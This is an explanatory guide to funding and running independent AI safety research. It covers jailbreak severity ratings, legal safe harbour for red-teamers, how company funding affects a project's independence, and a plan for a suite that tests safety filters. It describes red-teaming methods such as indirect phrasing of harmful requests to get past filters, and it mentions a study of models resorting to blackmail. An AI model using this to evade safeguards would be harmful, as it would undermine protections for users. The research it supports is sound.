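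Outsiders can read the Frontier Model Forum's publications and try to influence them. The Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents a shared way to rate how dangerous a cyber jailbreak is. Assessors score what the jailbreak lets an attacker do, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. The Forum is accepting comments from anyone until 21 December 2026.

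An earlier draft by Anthropic and its partners used almost the same four scores. Anthropic adds them up to place a jailbreak on a scale from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere scores 0 overall, however clever it is. Anthropic can raise the final level but not lower it.

Publishing a jailbreak also raises its severity score. A technique gets the maximum score for discoverability if it is already public, and zero if it took months of specialist work or a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. This is sensible as a measure of danger, but reporters can expect companies to use it as an argument against publishing.

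The Forum still has to check whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. The volunteers could help by separately rating a few published cases and submitting a comment with the ones on which they disagreed. They wouldn't need access to a company's systems.

### The case for a safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues argued in 2024 that companies' rules were discouraging the research that would make their models safer. Most large developers' terms of service banned the methods researchers use to find flaws. Honest researchers may follow these terms, especially if they need the same account for other work. Attackers ignore them, so they could know more about a weakness than the people trying to fix it.

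The researchers knew of cases where Anthropic, OpenAI, Inflection and the image-generator company Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its model reproduced copyrighted images, and replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars. The researchers gave few details of the other cases, to protect the people involved. They acknowledged that their sample was skewed because it left out anyone who had been too worried to start. They did not estimate how common suspensions were, and they described OpenAI's enforcement as often lax.

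They proposed two protections:

- **Legal:** a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. In the United States, it could otherwise try to use laws against unauthorised computer access or against bypassing copyright protection.
- **Technical:** a company would try not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and would restore any that it suspended by mistake.

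In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, respect other people's data and avoid disrupting the service. The company could not be the sole judge of whether they had acted in good faith. Anyone who broke the law or caused harm would lose the protection.

#### Why companies set limits

The legal promise is easy for a company to make, because it can see how a researcher behaves before deciding whether the promise applies. Protecting accounts is much harder, because the company has to decide whether to block a dangerous request when it arrives. Learning a month later that the sender was acting in bad faith may be too late.

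Anthropic's safeguards on Fable 5 are meant to block much professional security work, including penetration testing and red-teaming. Anthropic says this is because the difference between a legitimate test and an attack lies in who is doing it and with whose permission. The company expects to keep the block until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

The number of banned accounts is also a problem. According to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, which is nearly 8,000 a day. Very few of those users are likely to have been researchers, but if even 1% claimed to be, staff would have to check about 80 claims a day.

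Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities and nonprofits could vet researchers. Each institution would get its own API keys, approve its own researchers and answer for any misuse. This seems the most practical option, because a university already knows who its researchers are. It would not help volunteers without an institution unless a nonprofit agreed to vouch for them. The alternative proposal, an independent appeal after a suspension, would be more useful to them.

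#### What has changed since 2024

Before the paper came out, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety. In a 2024 copy of its bounty rules, OpenAI promised to protect research on "model issues" that followed the policy, though it would rarely pay for such work. Researchers should check that the current rules still include this protection, because OpenAI's usage policies now ban unsolicited safety testing.

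Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) made the argument to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research. The Justice Department has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy does not clearly cover someone who tests whether a chatbot will write hate speech, and it does not stop a company from suing.

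The most significant change came from the bounty industry. In January, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbour for AI research, which its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, to waive some of its terms of service, and to support the researcher if someone else sues. In its guidance, HackerOne cites the proposal by Klyman and colleagues and says that companies should not decide alone what counts as good faith, or withdraw the protection retroactively.

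Each company has to switch on HackerOne's AI safe harbour, whereas HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research is on by default for new programmes. The AI safe harbour covers only the company's own systems, so a researcher who tests one developer's model inside another firm's product may need permission from both. Neither the announcement nor the guidance commits companies to keeping researchers' accounts open. The EU Code protects accounts, but only those of evaluators the company has admitted.

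A company can use HackerOne without adopting the AI safe harbour. Anthropic uses the platform, but its security bounty's rules give it "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher is acting in good faith. Longpre and colleagues objected to this wording in 2024. Researchers can look for the safe-harbour badge on a programme's page. If it is missing, they should describe their planned tests to the company and get written permission before sending anything its policy forbids.

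## How company support affects independence

In medicine, company-funded studies tend to favour the funder's products. Nobody seems to have measured whether the same is true of AI safety research, though some of the same incentives exist. Accepting $1,000 in credits probably poses little danger to a small project's independence. An agreement that lets a company control what the project publishes, or see its test questions in advance, can do much more harm.

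### Whether funding shifts findings

The best evidence comes from reviews of drug and medical device research. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, updated its review of industry sponsorship in 2017. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the update covered 75 studies, which together compared more than 8,000 trials. Each study grouped medical research by funder and compared the results.

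The Cochrane reviewers found that industry-sponsored research was about 27% more likely to report that a product worked, and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 60 of every 100 independent studies reported a benefit, about 76 of 100 sponsored ones would. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier version of the review also found sponsored studies less likely to find harms. The updated review had too little data on harms to confirm this.

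The usual quality checks did not explain the difference. A company can get a flattering result without faking anything, for example by comparing its drug with a low dose of a rival's drug, or by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. Someone who reads only the published methods may not notice either practice.

Sponsored research doesn't always exaggerate. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled animal studies of statins, which lower cholesterol, and found larger benefits in those without industry funding. Conclusions still favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies, compared with 21 of 28 others, though that difference could be due to chance. The smaller effects make sense if a company wants accurate results before it pays for human trials. An AI company deciding whether to release a model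 has a similar reason to want accurate tests, at least for its own use.

#### What researchers have measured in AI

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares how technology and tobacco companies fund universities. Abdalla and Abdalla argued that both industries use the money to look socially responsible, influence universities' decisions, shape scientists' research plans and find sympathetic academics. The comparison illustrates how funding could influence research, but can't establish how often funded AI researchers reach different results.

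Later studies have mostly counted financial ties. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. About 12% of the industry-funded papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of those with other funding and 2% of those with none. Industry-funded papers also tended to cite one another.

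Those citation figures don't show that the funding led to the citations. Companies may choose researchers who were already successful, or give them enough computing power to do more ambitious work. Gnewuch and Ruas also counted only funding that authors acknowledged, so the true share is probably higher.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) used a broader measure and found a conflict of interest in one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing. It took no position on whether these conflicts were harmful. Neither study tested whether company-funded researchers report safer or more capable models than other researchers do, which is the most important question here.

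#### How far the medical evidence carries over

The medical evidence applies best when an AI company pays for a test of its own model and helps design it. A company that gives research credits usually has much less control. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* includes 409 industry-sponsored trials, and in 123 of them only industry analysts handled the data. A company that gives the two volunteers credits for their test suite does not handle their data.

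Many AI tests are also easier to check than drug trials, which can take years to repeat. Anyone could rerun the volunteers' 5,000 short tests for about $40. This protection disappears if the model isn't public or the questions are secret.

But AI research lacks some of medicine's defences against bias. Most clinical trial reports declare who paid, and trials of similar drugs often measure similar outcomes, so reviewers can compare large numbers of them. Two AI safety tests of the same model may measure entirely different things. A review like Cochrane's would therefore be hard to run on AI safety research, so the lack of measured bias is only weak evidence that there is none.

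### Who chooses the questions

A company can influence a field by funding research on some questions and not others, even if it never changes a result. The topic lists described earlier cover how models behave and how AI affects society. Thinking Machines Lab's list also suits the training service its credits pay for.

None of the lists includes the company's own conduct. A researcher might want to study whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, how Anthropic lobbies governments, or whether a few developers have too much market power. OpenAI invites proposals on other questions, so the researcher could apply there, but would have to ask the company to fund an investigation of itself.

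There are good replies to this criticism. OpenAI's economic policy grants were open to its critics, and the blackmail study by Anthropic's fellows included Anthropic's own models. All funders have priorities, and a company that sees its models' failures every day may know which technical questions are most urgent.

The form of support can also favor some kinds of research over others, even if nobody at the company wants to discourage any of them. A company that offers only credits makes experiments on models cheaper, but it doesn't help with work like Wang and colleagues' scoring of the White House commitments, which took a lot of researchers' time and few if any API calls.

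Gnewuch and Ruas cite an earlier finding that 59% of top-journal papers on the ethical and social implications of AI had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. The figure doesn't show what those authors would have studied without the ties. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) adds that technology companies also control much of the data needed to study their products, so a researcher who finds other funding may still need a company's cooperation.

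Companies could make this criticism easier to test by publishing the titles of the projects they support and how many they reject in each topic area. Some steering seems likely, but nobody yet knows how much good research it displaces.

### How credits tie a project to one company

The volunteers could spend $1,000 in cash on testing models from four developers, renting a computer to run an open-weight model, or paying someone to check their labels. They can spend $1,000 in Anthropic credits only on Claude, at Anthropic's prices and under its usage policy, and only while Anthropic keeps their account open.

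Free credits can affect results even if the volunteers are scrupulous. Suppose they run their test suite 25 times on Claude with free credits, and once on each rival model with their own money. They will find more of Claude's failures. They will also have more chances to fix badly worded instructions that make Claude score poorly, while missing similar problems with the rivals. Both effects make the comparison unfair, though it's hard to predict which company benefits.

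The best argument for credits is that companies can afford to give more in credits than in cash. At the margin used earlier, $1,000 in credits costs Anthropic about $600, so the realistic alternative might be $600 in cash. The credits are the better offer if the volunteers already planned to spend $1,000 on Claude, because they can then spend that money on other things. If they needed only $300 of Claude usage, the cash would be better.

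Projects can also loosen the tie by collecting credits from several developers, or by using AWS credits on Bedrock.

### Whether companies buy a good reputation cheaply

Outside grants are small compared with what AI companies spend on research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. OpenAI's $10 million Superalignment programme equalled 0.2% of that. A thousand research awards of $1,000 each would cost OpenAI about $670,000 to provide, or just over 0.01%.

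Comparing these grants with the companies' own safety spending would be fairer, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to publish a separate figure for it. Critics can reasonably say that outside support is cheap for the companies, but they can't show from public figures that it is a small share of the companies' safety budgets.

The companies give reasons other than publicity for funding outsiders. OpenAI has said that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wants to support approaches developed outside the leading companies. Anthropic describes its fellowship as a way to produce safety research and bring people into the field. These reasons can be sincere even if the companies also benefit from good publicity.

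A gift that costs a company little can still be very useful to the recipient. For example, $1,000 in credits might let the volunteers find a dangerous gap in several filters. The criticism is strongest when a company uses small awards to suggest that outsiders have checked its models, especially if it hasn't given them the access they would need to do so.

Well-known organisations can also raise large sums from independent sources. In August 2026 METR reported that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a grant of $22.7 million in October from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Each amount is larger than the companies' pooled AI Safety Fund, which totals just over $10 million for all its grantees. Two unknown volunteers would find it much harder to attract such donors.

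### The FrontierMath case

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI created to test AI models. It is the clearest public example of how company money can damage trust in a safety-related project, even though nobody has shown that the money changed any model's score.

| Date | What the public learned |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | Epoch announces the benchmark without mentioning OpenAI |
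| 20 December 2024 | OpenAI reports that its o3 model solved 25% of the problems; Epoch's paper thanks OpenAI for its support |
| January 2025 | Epoch confirms that OpenAI paid for the problems, owns them and can see most of the solutions |
| April 2025 | Epoch publishes its own test of the released o3, with a score of about 10% |
| June 2026 | Epoch corrects errors in 42% of the problems |

#### What Epoch disclosed

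More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. They signed NDAs and were told not to discuss the problems by email or write them in common online editors. Many people understandably assumed that no AI company would see the problems.

OpenAI commissioned 300 of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owned these problems and had their statements and solutions, except for the solutions to a planned set of 50, which Epoch would withhold. An investor, Nat Friedman, had funded an earlier pilot.

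Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name the company in public. It asked before the November launch but got permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3. Epoch did not acknowledge OpenAI in the first four versions of its paper. In the fifth, it thanked the company for its "support in creating the benchmark" but did not say who owned the benchmark or had access to it.

The rest became public after a complaint in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that contributors had not known about the funding. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. He wrote that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder.

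Epoch later said the agreement had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but that it had not done so systematically. This differs slightly from the earlier account, though the two are compatible if the contract banned only naming OpenAI and describing its access. Epoch is more responsible under the later account, because it could have given every mathematician a partial warning.

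#### Why access mattered

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. Commenters asked Epoch to get the agreement in writing, though one contributor pointed out that outsiders would still struggle to check whether OpenAI was keeping to it.

The agreement still allowed OpenAI to test many experimental versions of a model on FrontierMath and continue with the ones that did best. None of them would have trained on the problems, but the final model could still score higher on them than on mathematics OpenAI had never seen. Competitors did not have that advantage. Some contributors may have wanted to help measure AI progress without helping a company speed it up, and they could not make that choice without knowing who had access to the problems.

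Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's report of o3's score was accurate but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on the withheld problem set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch was still developing that set, although Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that it already existed.

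The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, thought the withheld set was a sham. OpenAI would see the problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them, while Epoch could not show them to rival developers without OpenAI's written permission. He is right that the set is much weaker than a fully secret test. Withholding the solutions still makes cheating harder, because someone at OpenAI would have to get the problems solved and keep quiet about it.

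Romer also expected that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch published its own result three months later. Epoch scored o3 at 10%, far below OpenAI's 25%, but OpenAI had tested an earlier version with different settings and a somewhat different set of problems. The gap is therefore not good evidence that OpenAI trained on the answers, though it does show how much a reader can miss by relying on a developer's own score.

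#### What Epoch changed

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch promised to tell future contributors about company funding and access before they start, and to make both public. It now lists its larger contracts with companies on its website.

Epoch AI also uses different terms for *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, a newer set of unsolved problems. Developers can pay to use the programs that check solutions, and Epoch promises to offer access uniformly and never exclusively. A company can still help pay for the work, but it can't buy an advantage unavailable to its competitors.

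Epoch still works with OpenAI. For 2026, it lists a FrontierMath data audit and work on a checking program, both with OpenAI, and a project with Google DeepMind. It also invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, another financial interest readers should know about. Most of its money comes from grants and donations, and it says it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners.

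A recent experiment shows that a developer can have its model tested without seeing the test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, tested Google's Gemini with encrypted questions. Protected hardware at Google hid the questions from the company and the model's weights from AVERI, and only AVERI graded the answers. This design solved FrontierMath's access problem, but AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score.

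### How METR and Apollo Research protect themselves

The evaluators METR and Apollo Research both test AI companies' models, but they have opposite rules on payment.

| | METR | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Payment for evaluations | None | Normally a fair market rate, and never dependent on the result |
| Other company money | None accepted | No separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate |
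| Personal conflicts | No donations from employees of leading AI developers, or made at their direction | Staff with a financial interest in a company do not work on its evaluation |

METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access and free tokens. METR does not depend on company cash, but it calls the free tokens "significant" and uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

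METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations from employees of leading AI developers, but METR used to be less strict. In an undated fundraising post, its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, said METR would accept donations from employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She also listed free model access among METR's conflicting incentives.

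Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) takes the opposite approach, arguing that evaluators should earn a fair fee, as in more established industries. An evaluator with many paying clients doesn't depend on any one of them, or on donors. But a client that paid the full fee may still not come back after a harsh report.

Apollo's published norms don't mention pooled funds, so it isn't clear whether grants from them count as company money under its rule. Apollo won one such grant from the AI Safety Fund, which gets some of its money from OpenAI and other developers. A small project that adopts a similar rule should decide whether these grants count before it applies for one.

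METR's experience shows that an organization can face pressure from companies even if it refuses their money. In METR's pilot with four companies in early 2026, the companies had no right to approve the final public report. Even so, METR says its need for good working relationships affected the pilot's design and some of its own judgments. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

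METR stands by its conclusions. Some of these choices would be reasonable for any careful researcher, and METR's openness about them helps readers. But while METR could probably buy most of its tokens with donors' money if it had to, it can't buy access to an unreleased model that a company refuses to share. Of the 15 evaluation reports on its website, METR wrote 12 in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, which publish their models' weights.

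The volunteers are in a better position than METR in this respect. They test filters that anyone can use, so a company that dislikes their results can take away their credits but can't easily stop the tests.

### Safeguards a project can adopt

| Safeguard | Evidence that it helps |
|---|---|
| Disclose support | Good evidence that it lets others look for bias; it does not remove the bias |
| Get publication rights in writing | Individual cases, such as FrontierMath |
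| Have several funders | Weak evidence from clinical trials |
| Limit any one funder's share | None for a particular limit |
| Test rival models | Little on its own; drug comparisons still tended to favour the sponsor |

#### Disclosure

Disclosure takes almost no effort, and without it the Cochrane reviewers could not have compared sponsored trials with others. But disclosure has limits, since they found that trials with declared industry funding were still more favourable.

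A project should disclose what the company did as well as what it gave. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* examined 192 trials that compared statins with other drugs. Of the 95 that declared industry funding, only 20 described the sponsor's role. The volunteers could expand the credit statement suggested earlier to say that Anthropic had no part in designing the tests or writing up the results.

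The statement should also cover personal ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises an article on AI policy for not disclosing the business affiliations of five of its 17 authors, including a senior job at Meta. If one of the volunteers takes a fellowship at Anthropic, the volunteers should tell readers of their next comparison.

#### Written publication rights

No study described here measures how much a publication clause reduces bias, but Epoch's agreement with OpenAI shows why a project needs one.

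Before accepting support, a project should get written confirmation that it can name the funder and publish negative results without approval. The company may reasonably ask to delay publication while it fixes a dangerous flaw. The EU Code's normal limit of 30 business days is a useful starting point, and a project should refuse a delay with no end date. If the test questions are secret, the agreement should state who can see them and whether the company may use them to train or compare models.

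#### Several funders and a limit on each

Among the highly cited trials mentioned earlier, results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with only industry funding and in about 80% of those with mixed funding. This fits the idea that a second funder helps protect independence, but 80% is still high, and companies may fund different kinds of trial alone than jointly.

A second funder also does less to protect a project's independence if it shares the first funder's interests. The investor Jaan Tallinn has supported both Epoch and the AI Safety Fund, and he was an early investor in Anthropic. His donations may come with no restrictions, but a project that reports on Anthropic should not treat them as independent of the company.

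A percentage limit works badly for very small projects. If the volunteers get a $650 grant from BlueDot Impact and $1,000 in credits from Anthropic, then Anthropic provides 61% of their support. Under a 50% limit, they would have to turn down $350 in credits, which would do little to make them more independent. They would do better to keep enough cash to run the whole suite once without Anthropic's help. A larger organisation with salaries to pay has more reason to set a limit, because losing its main funder could force it to close. It should count credits at list price when it calculates each funder's share.

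#### Tests on rival models

Testing several companies' models lets readers compare one developer's results with others', but the comparison can still favour the sponsor. The statin trials all compared drugs, and they were much more likely to favour a drug if its maker had paid for the trial. An AI tester could similarly favour a sponsor by using an old version of a rival's model, giving the rival's model less time to reason, or adjusting the instructions until the sponsor's model does well.

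The volunteers should therefore choose the models, settings and number of attempts before they see any scores, and adjust each model by the same amount. Publishing this plan may not be enough to prevent bias. Among sponsored trials, 90% of those with a public protocol favoured the sponsor, compared with 84% of those without one, though the difference could be due to chance.

The volunteers should also publish the code, most of the test questions and all the models' answers, so a rival developer that thinks the comparison is unfair can rerun it. They should keep a few hundred questions private to check later whether models were trained on the public ones.

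## A worked plan for one project

The two volunteers should apply for Anthropic's safety credits before its review on 4 January 2027, find an academic partner in time for OpenAI's March review, and look outside the AI companies for money to pay themselves. They don't need a fiscal sponsor (a nonprofit that receives funds for an unincorporated group) until they find a grant that only an organisation can accept.

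### What the project needs

Suppose the volunteers plan to release new versions of the suite in February, May, August and November. For each release, they want to run all 5,000 tests five times on a Claude model and five times on an OpenAI model, to see how consistently each model works as a filter. At $40 for each run of the full suite, this costs $800 a year per company, or about $1,000 with trial runs and mistakes. They also want to test an open-weight model, which takes 50 hours a year on a rented computer at an illustrative $3 an hour.

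| Need | Cost in 2027 | Can credits meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Model usage | $2,000 | Yes, with API credits from both companies |
| Computing for the open-weight model | $150 | Yes, with cloud credits |
| Paid maintenance, five hours a week at $50 an hour for 50 weeks | $12,500 | No |
| Users | The volunteers' time | No |
| A contact for reporting flaws | Nothing | No; anyone can send a report |

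Credits could cover at most $2,150 of the $14,650, or about 15%. They are still worth seeking first because the applications are short and the results would strengthen a later request for money.

### Which channels are open

| Channel | Two volunteers | University researcher | Nonprofit | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic safety credits | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for safety research |
| OpenAI research credits | Only through a partner | Yes | Yes, for research | Only if it is a research organisation |
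| Claude for Open Source | Not yet | In their own name, if they maintain a widely used project | Staff, on the same terms | Staff, on the same terms |
| OpenAI's open-source programmes | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| Cloud credits | Perhaps Microsoft's first $1,000 | Research credits | Nonprofit or research credits | Startup credits |
| Foresight Institute grants | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

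A university researcher can apply for both research awards and can use AWS research credits to pay for the rented computer. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes an offer of three ChatGPT Plus seats, which don't cover API calls. A nonprofit should put more effort into grants, since it can sign a grant agreement. A startup should apply to the cloud providers first, and can still ask Anthropic for safety credits.

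The volunteers' best chance of a larger award may be OpenAI's *Codex open source fund*, which offers open-source projects up to $25,000 in API credits for its models and command-line coding tool. The announcement is undated and the fund totals $1 million, so 40 maximum awards would use it up. The volunteers should ask whether any money is left and whether the credits can be used to test filters.

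OpenAI's newer maintainer programme also offers API credits for release workflows, among other uses. The volunteers could argue that testing each new version of the suite is part of releasing it. OpenAI limits several answers on the form to 500 characters, or about 80 words, so the volunteers should use the first sentence to name the filters that depend on the suite.

Claude for Open Source is harder to get. Anthropic looks for 500 dependent repositories, 100 dependent packages or 200,000 monthly downloads, among other criteria, and a new test suite is unlikely to reach any of these in a year. The project could more easily qualify by accepting changes from 20 outside contributors within 12 months. The volunteers could invite speakers of other languages to add tests, which would also improve the suite. Anthropic may ignore trivial contributions, so each person should add something useful.

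### Whether to find a host or fiscal sponsor

For OpenAI's research credits, the volunteers need a research partner more than a sponsor. OpenAI won't transfer the credits to a new institution, so the partner should be someone who expects to stay at the same one until the credits run out, rather than a doctoral student who graduates in June.

A fiscal sponsor accepts grants for a project, pays its bills and handles its tax filings, usually for a share of the money. Northeastern University School of Law's *Nonprofit QA Resource Fiscal Sponsorships* (2025) advises projects to compare sponsors' missions, fees and administrative support. Small projects should check the entry conditions first, as these rule out two of the four sponsors considered here:

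- Convergence Analysis' *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research* offers a fee of about 7% and an answer within two weeks of an introductory call. But it wants projects that spend at least $100,000 a year, nearly seven times the volunteers' budget.
- Software Freedom Conservancy generally turns down projects less than a year old and expects an active community.
- Ashgro's *FAQs* describe a sponsor for AI safety projects, including small and temporary ones, that typically charges 5–10%. The project legally becomes Ashgro's and its leader becomes an Ashgro employee.
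- Open Source Collective supports more than 2,500 open-source projects. The PHP project, which uses it, reports a 10% fee plus 1–5% for processing payments.

Under the kind of arrangement Ashgro offers, the sponsor has ultimate control of the project's assets, according to *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship*. That is a lot of control to give up for five hours of paid work a week, so Open Source Collective suits the volunteers better. They would need to raise about $14,700 to have $12,500 left after fees of up to 15%.

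However, some foundations can give only to US public charities, which include Ashgro but not Open Source Collective. The volunteers should therefore ask a funder what it requires before choosing a sponsor.

A sponsor is worth its fee if it lets the volunteers accept a grant they would otherwise have to refuse, since they keep at least 85% of the money. It isn't worth the fee just to get Anthropic's credits, which they can get without a sponsor. Being sponsored by a nonprofit might also make them eligible for OpenAI's research credits, but OpenAI doesn't say whether sponsored projects qualify, and an academic partner can apply without charging a fee.

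If a funder will pay individuals, the volunteers could accept a small grant as personal income. Open Collective's *Fiscal Hosts* also describes how individuals can raise money through its platform without a sponsor if they accept the legal responsibility themselves. In January, the volunteers need only ask Open Source Collective whether the suite would qualify.

### A calendar for 2027

Anthropic's first three reviews of the year fall on 4 January, 1 February and 1 March. OpenAI publishes the months of its reviews but not the days, so the partner should apply by the end of February.

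OpenAI's pages also give different deadlines for delivering credits. If the March review ends on the 31st and the partner hears that day, the credits should arrive by 28 April according to OpenAI's grants portal, or by 12 May under the FAQ's six-week limit. The volunteers should therefore schedule the May release for the second half of the month.

Even that may be optimistic. One applicant reported on OpenAI's developer forum that they had applied in April, apparently in 2024, were accepted in late August, and still had no credits after the promised three weeks. OpenAI paused the programme later that year to update its systems and reopened it in February 2025. One old complaint is weak evidence of current delays, but the volunteers shouldn't promise anyone results that depend on these credits.

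To pay for maintenance, the volunteers could try the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds work on AI security and other topics. Its *Request for Proposals* is open to individuals and teams, with a deadline at the end of each quarter and a target of eight weeks for decisions. Its *Secure AI Grant* has a much higher bar for proposals outside the work it lists. The volunteers should ask whether a test suite for filters would fit, and check the dates, since both calls are from 2025.

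| Date | What the volunteers do | What they pay |
|---|---|---|
| By 3 January | Apply to Anthropic; ask OpenAI about its open-source fund | Nothing |
| 4 January | Watch for Anthropic's answer over the following week | Nothing |
| Late February | Release the first version; the partner applies to OpenAI | $40 for one run on an OpenAI model |
| March | OpenAI reviews applications; Foresight's deadline is the 31st | Nothing |
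| Late April to mid-May | Check that OpenAI's credits have arrived | Nothing |
| Late May | Release the second version; expect Foresight's answer by the 26th | Nothing, if the credits have arrived |
| June | If OpenAI said no in March, the partner tries again with the new results | Nothing |
| August | Release the third version | Nothing |
| November | Release the fourth version; check how many credits remain | Nothing |
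| December | Publish the year's results; the partner applies for more OpenAI credits if needed | Nothing |

The volunteers also pay $150 for the rented computer over the year, so they spend $190 if both companies approve them on the first attempt. If both refuse all year, they can run the suite once per release on each company's model instead of five times. Those eight runs cost $320, bringing the total to $470. They should set that much aside before January so they can finish the study without any credits.

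This budget leaves the maintenance unpaid until a grant arrives. If Foresight says no in May, the applicants can apply again by 30 June, but they should plan a year of work they are willing to do for free.

### The application

Anthropic may reject an application for any reason and doesn't explain its decisions. OpenAI says it checks whether a proposal is relevant and fits the programme's priorities. The criteria from Thinking Machines Lab, described earlier, are the most useful for a test suite because they cover validity and reproducibility.

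The half-page draft below, addressed to Anthropic, tries to meet all of these criteria. The pilot results are invented.

> Do AI safety filters miss more harmful requests when people phrase them indirectly? Many developers build filters by giving a model like Claude a set of written rules. If they test these only on blunt requests, they may not know what gets through. Our open-source suite contains 2,000 harmful requests in blunt wording, the same 2,000 in indirect wording, and 1,000 harmless requests on similar topics. Claude reads the rules and one request, then answers "block" or "allow" with a short reason. We will run each test five times at each of four releases in 2027 and compare the error rates. In a pilot with 200 pairs, an open-weight model missed 12 blunt requests and 30 indirect ones. The 20 full runs use 150 million input tokens and 50 million output tokens, which cost $800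 at $2 and $10 per million. We also request $80 for 20 samples of 500 tests and $120 for failed runs, which brings the total to $1,000. Claude will only classify requests. We will not ask it to carry them out or try to bypass its safeguards, and we will test refusals on an open-weight model that we run ourselves. We will publish the code, all scores and 4,500 requests by December 2027, whatever we find, and disclose the credits. We will keep 500 requests private to check whether later models have trained on the public ones. If we find a serious flaw, we will tell the developer first and allow 30 business days for a fix. Our team has two maintainers, and three filter projects run our suite before each release (links attached).

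The matched pairs are the strongest part of the method, because without them a higher error rate on the indirect requests might come from differences in topic and not wording. The pilot shows that the team can do the work and that there is probably an effect. The budget lets a reviewer check the sum in a minute.

The plan for harmful material describes what Anthropic should expect from the account. The volunteers have to keep to it even after Anthropic approves the credits.

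For OpenAI, the partner would be the lead applicant. The partner should replace Claude with an OpenAI model, recalculate the budget at that model's price, and ask for written permission to send the harmful requests. No application should include any of the 500 private requests. OpenAI, for example, accepts no duty to keep applications to its open-source program confidential.

A weak version might read like this:

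> We are building a suite to make AI safer. We plan to attack Claude with thousands of jailbreaks to find its weaknesses, and we will share our findings with the community. We would like as many credits as possible, to cover our API usage and support our maintainers. We would also like early access to new models and a long-term partnership with Anthropic.

This version has no question for the tests to answer, so a reviewer can't judge whether the method would work. The jailbreaks would violate the usage policy, and the applicants don't seem to know that credits don't exempt them from it. They also ask for pay for maintainers and early access to models, which the programme doesn't provide. "As many credits as possible" suggests that they haven't worked out what the tests cost. They promise to share findings but don't tell Anthropic what they will publish, when, or how they will handle a dangerous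 flaw.

The first two sentences could go in almost any AI safety application. Replacing them with the result of one small test would improve the application more than any other change.

### What can go wrong

| Failure | Sign | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection without notice | No email from Anthropic within a week of the review | Pay for one run per release and reapply with new results |
| Suspended account | A warning, or a login that stops working | Stop the tests, appeal, and continue on the open-weight model |
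| Late credits | Nothing six weeks after OpenAI's acceptance | Send the acceptance email to support and pay for one run |
| Credits about to expire | More than half left after six months | Bring forward the most expensive tests |
| Closed round | A deadline that has passed, or no open call | Join the mailing list and keep an application ready |
| A suite that works with only one company's models | Other models' answers fail for reasons of format | Fix the scoring before the next release |

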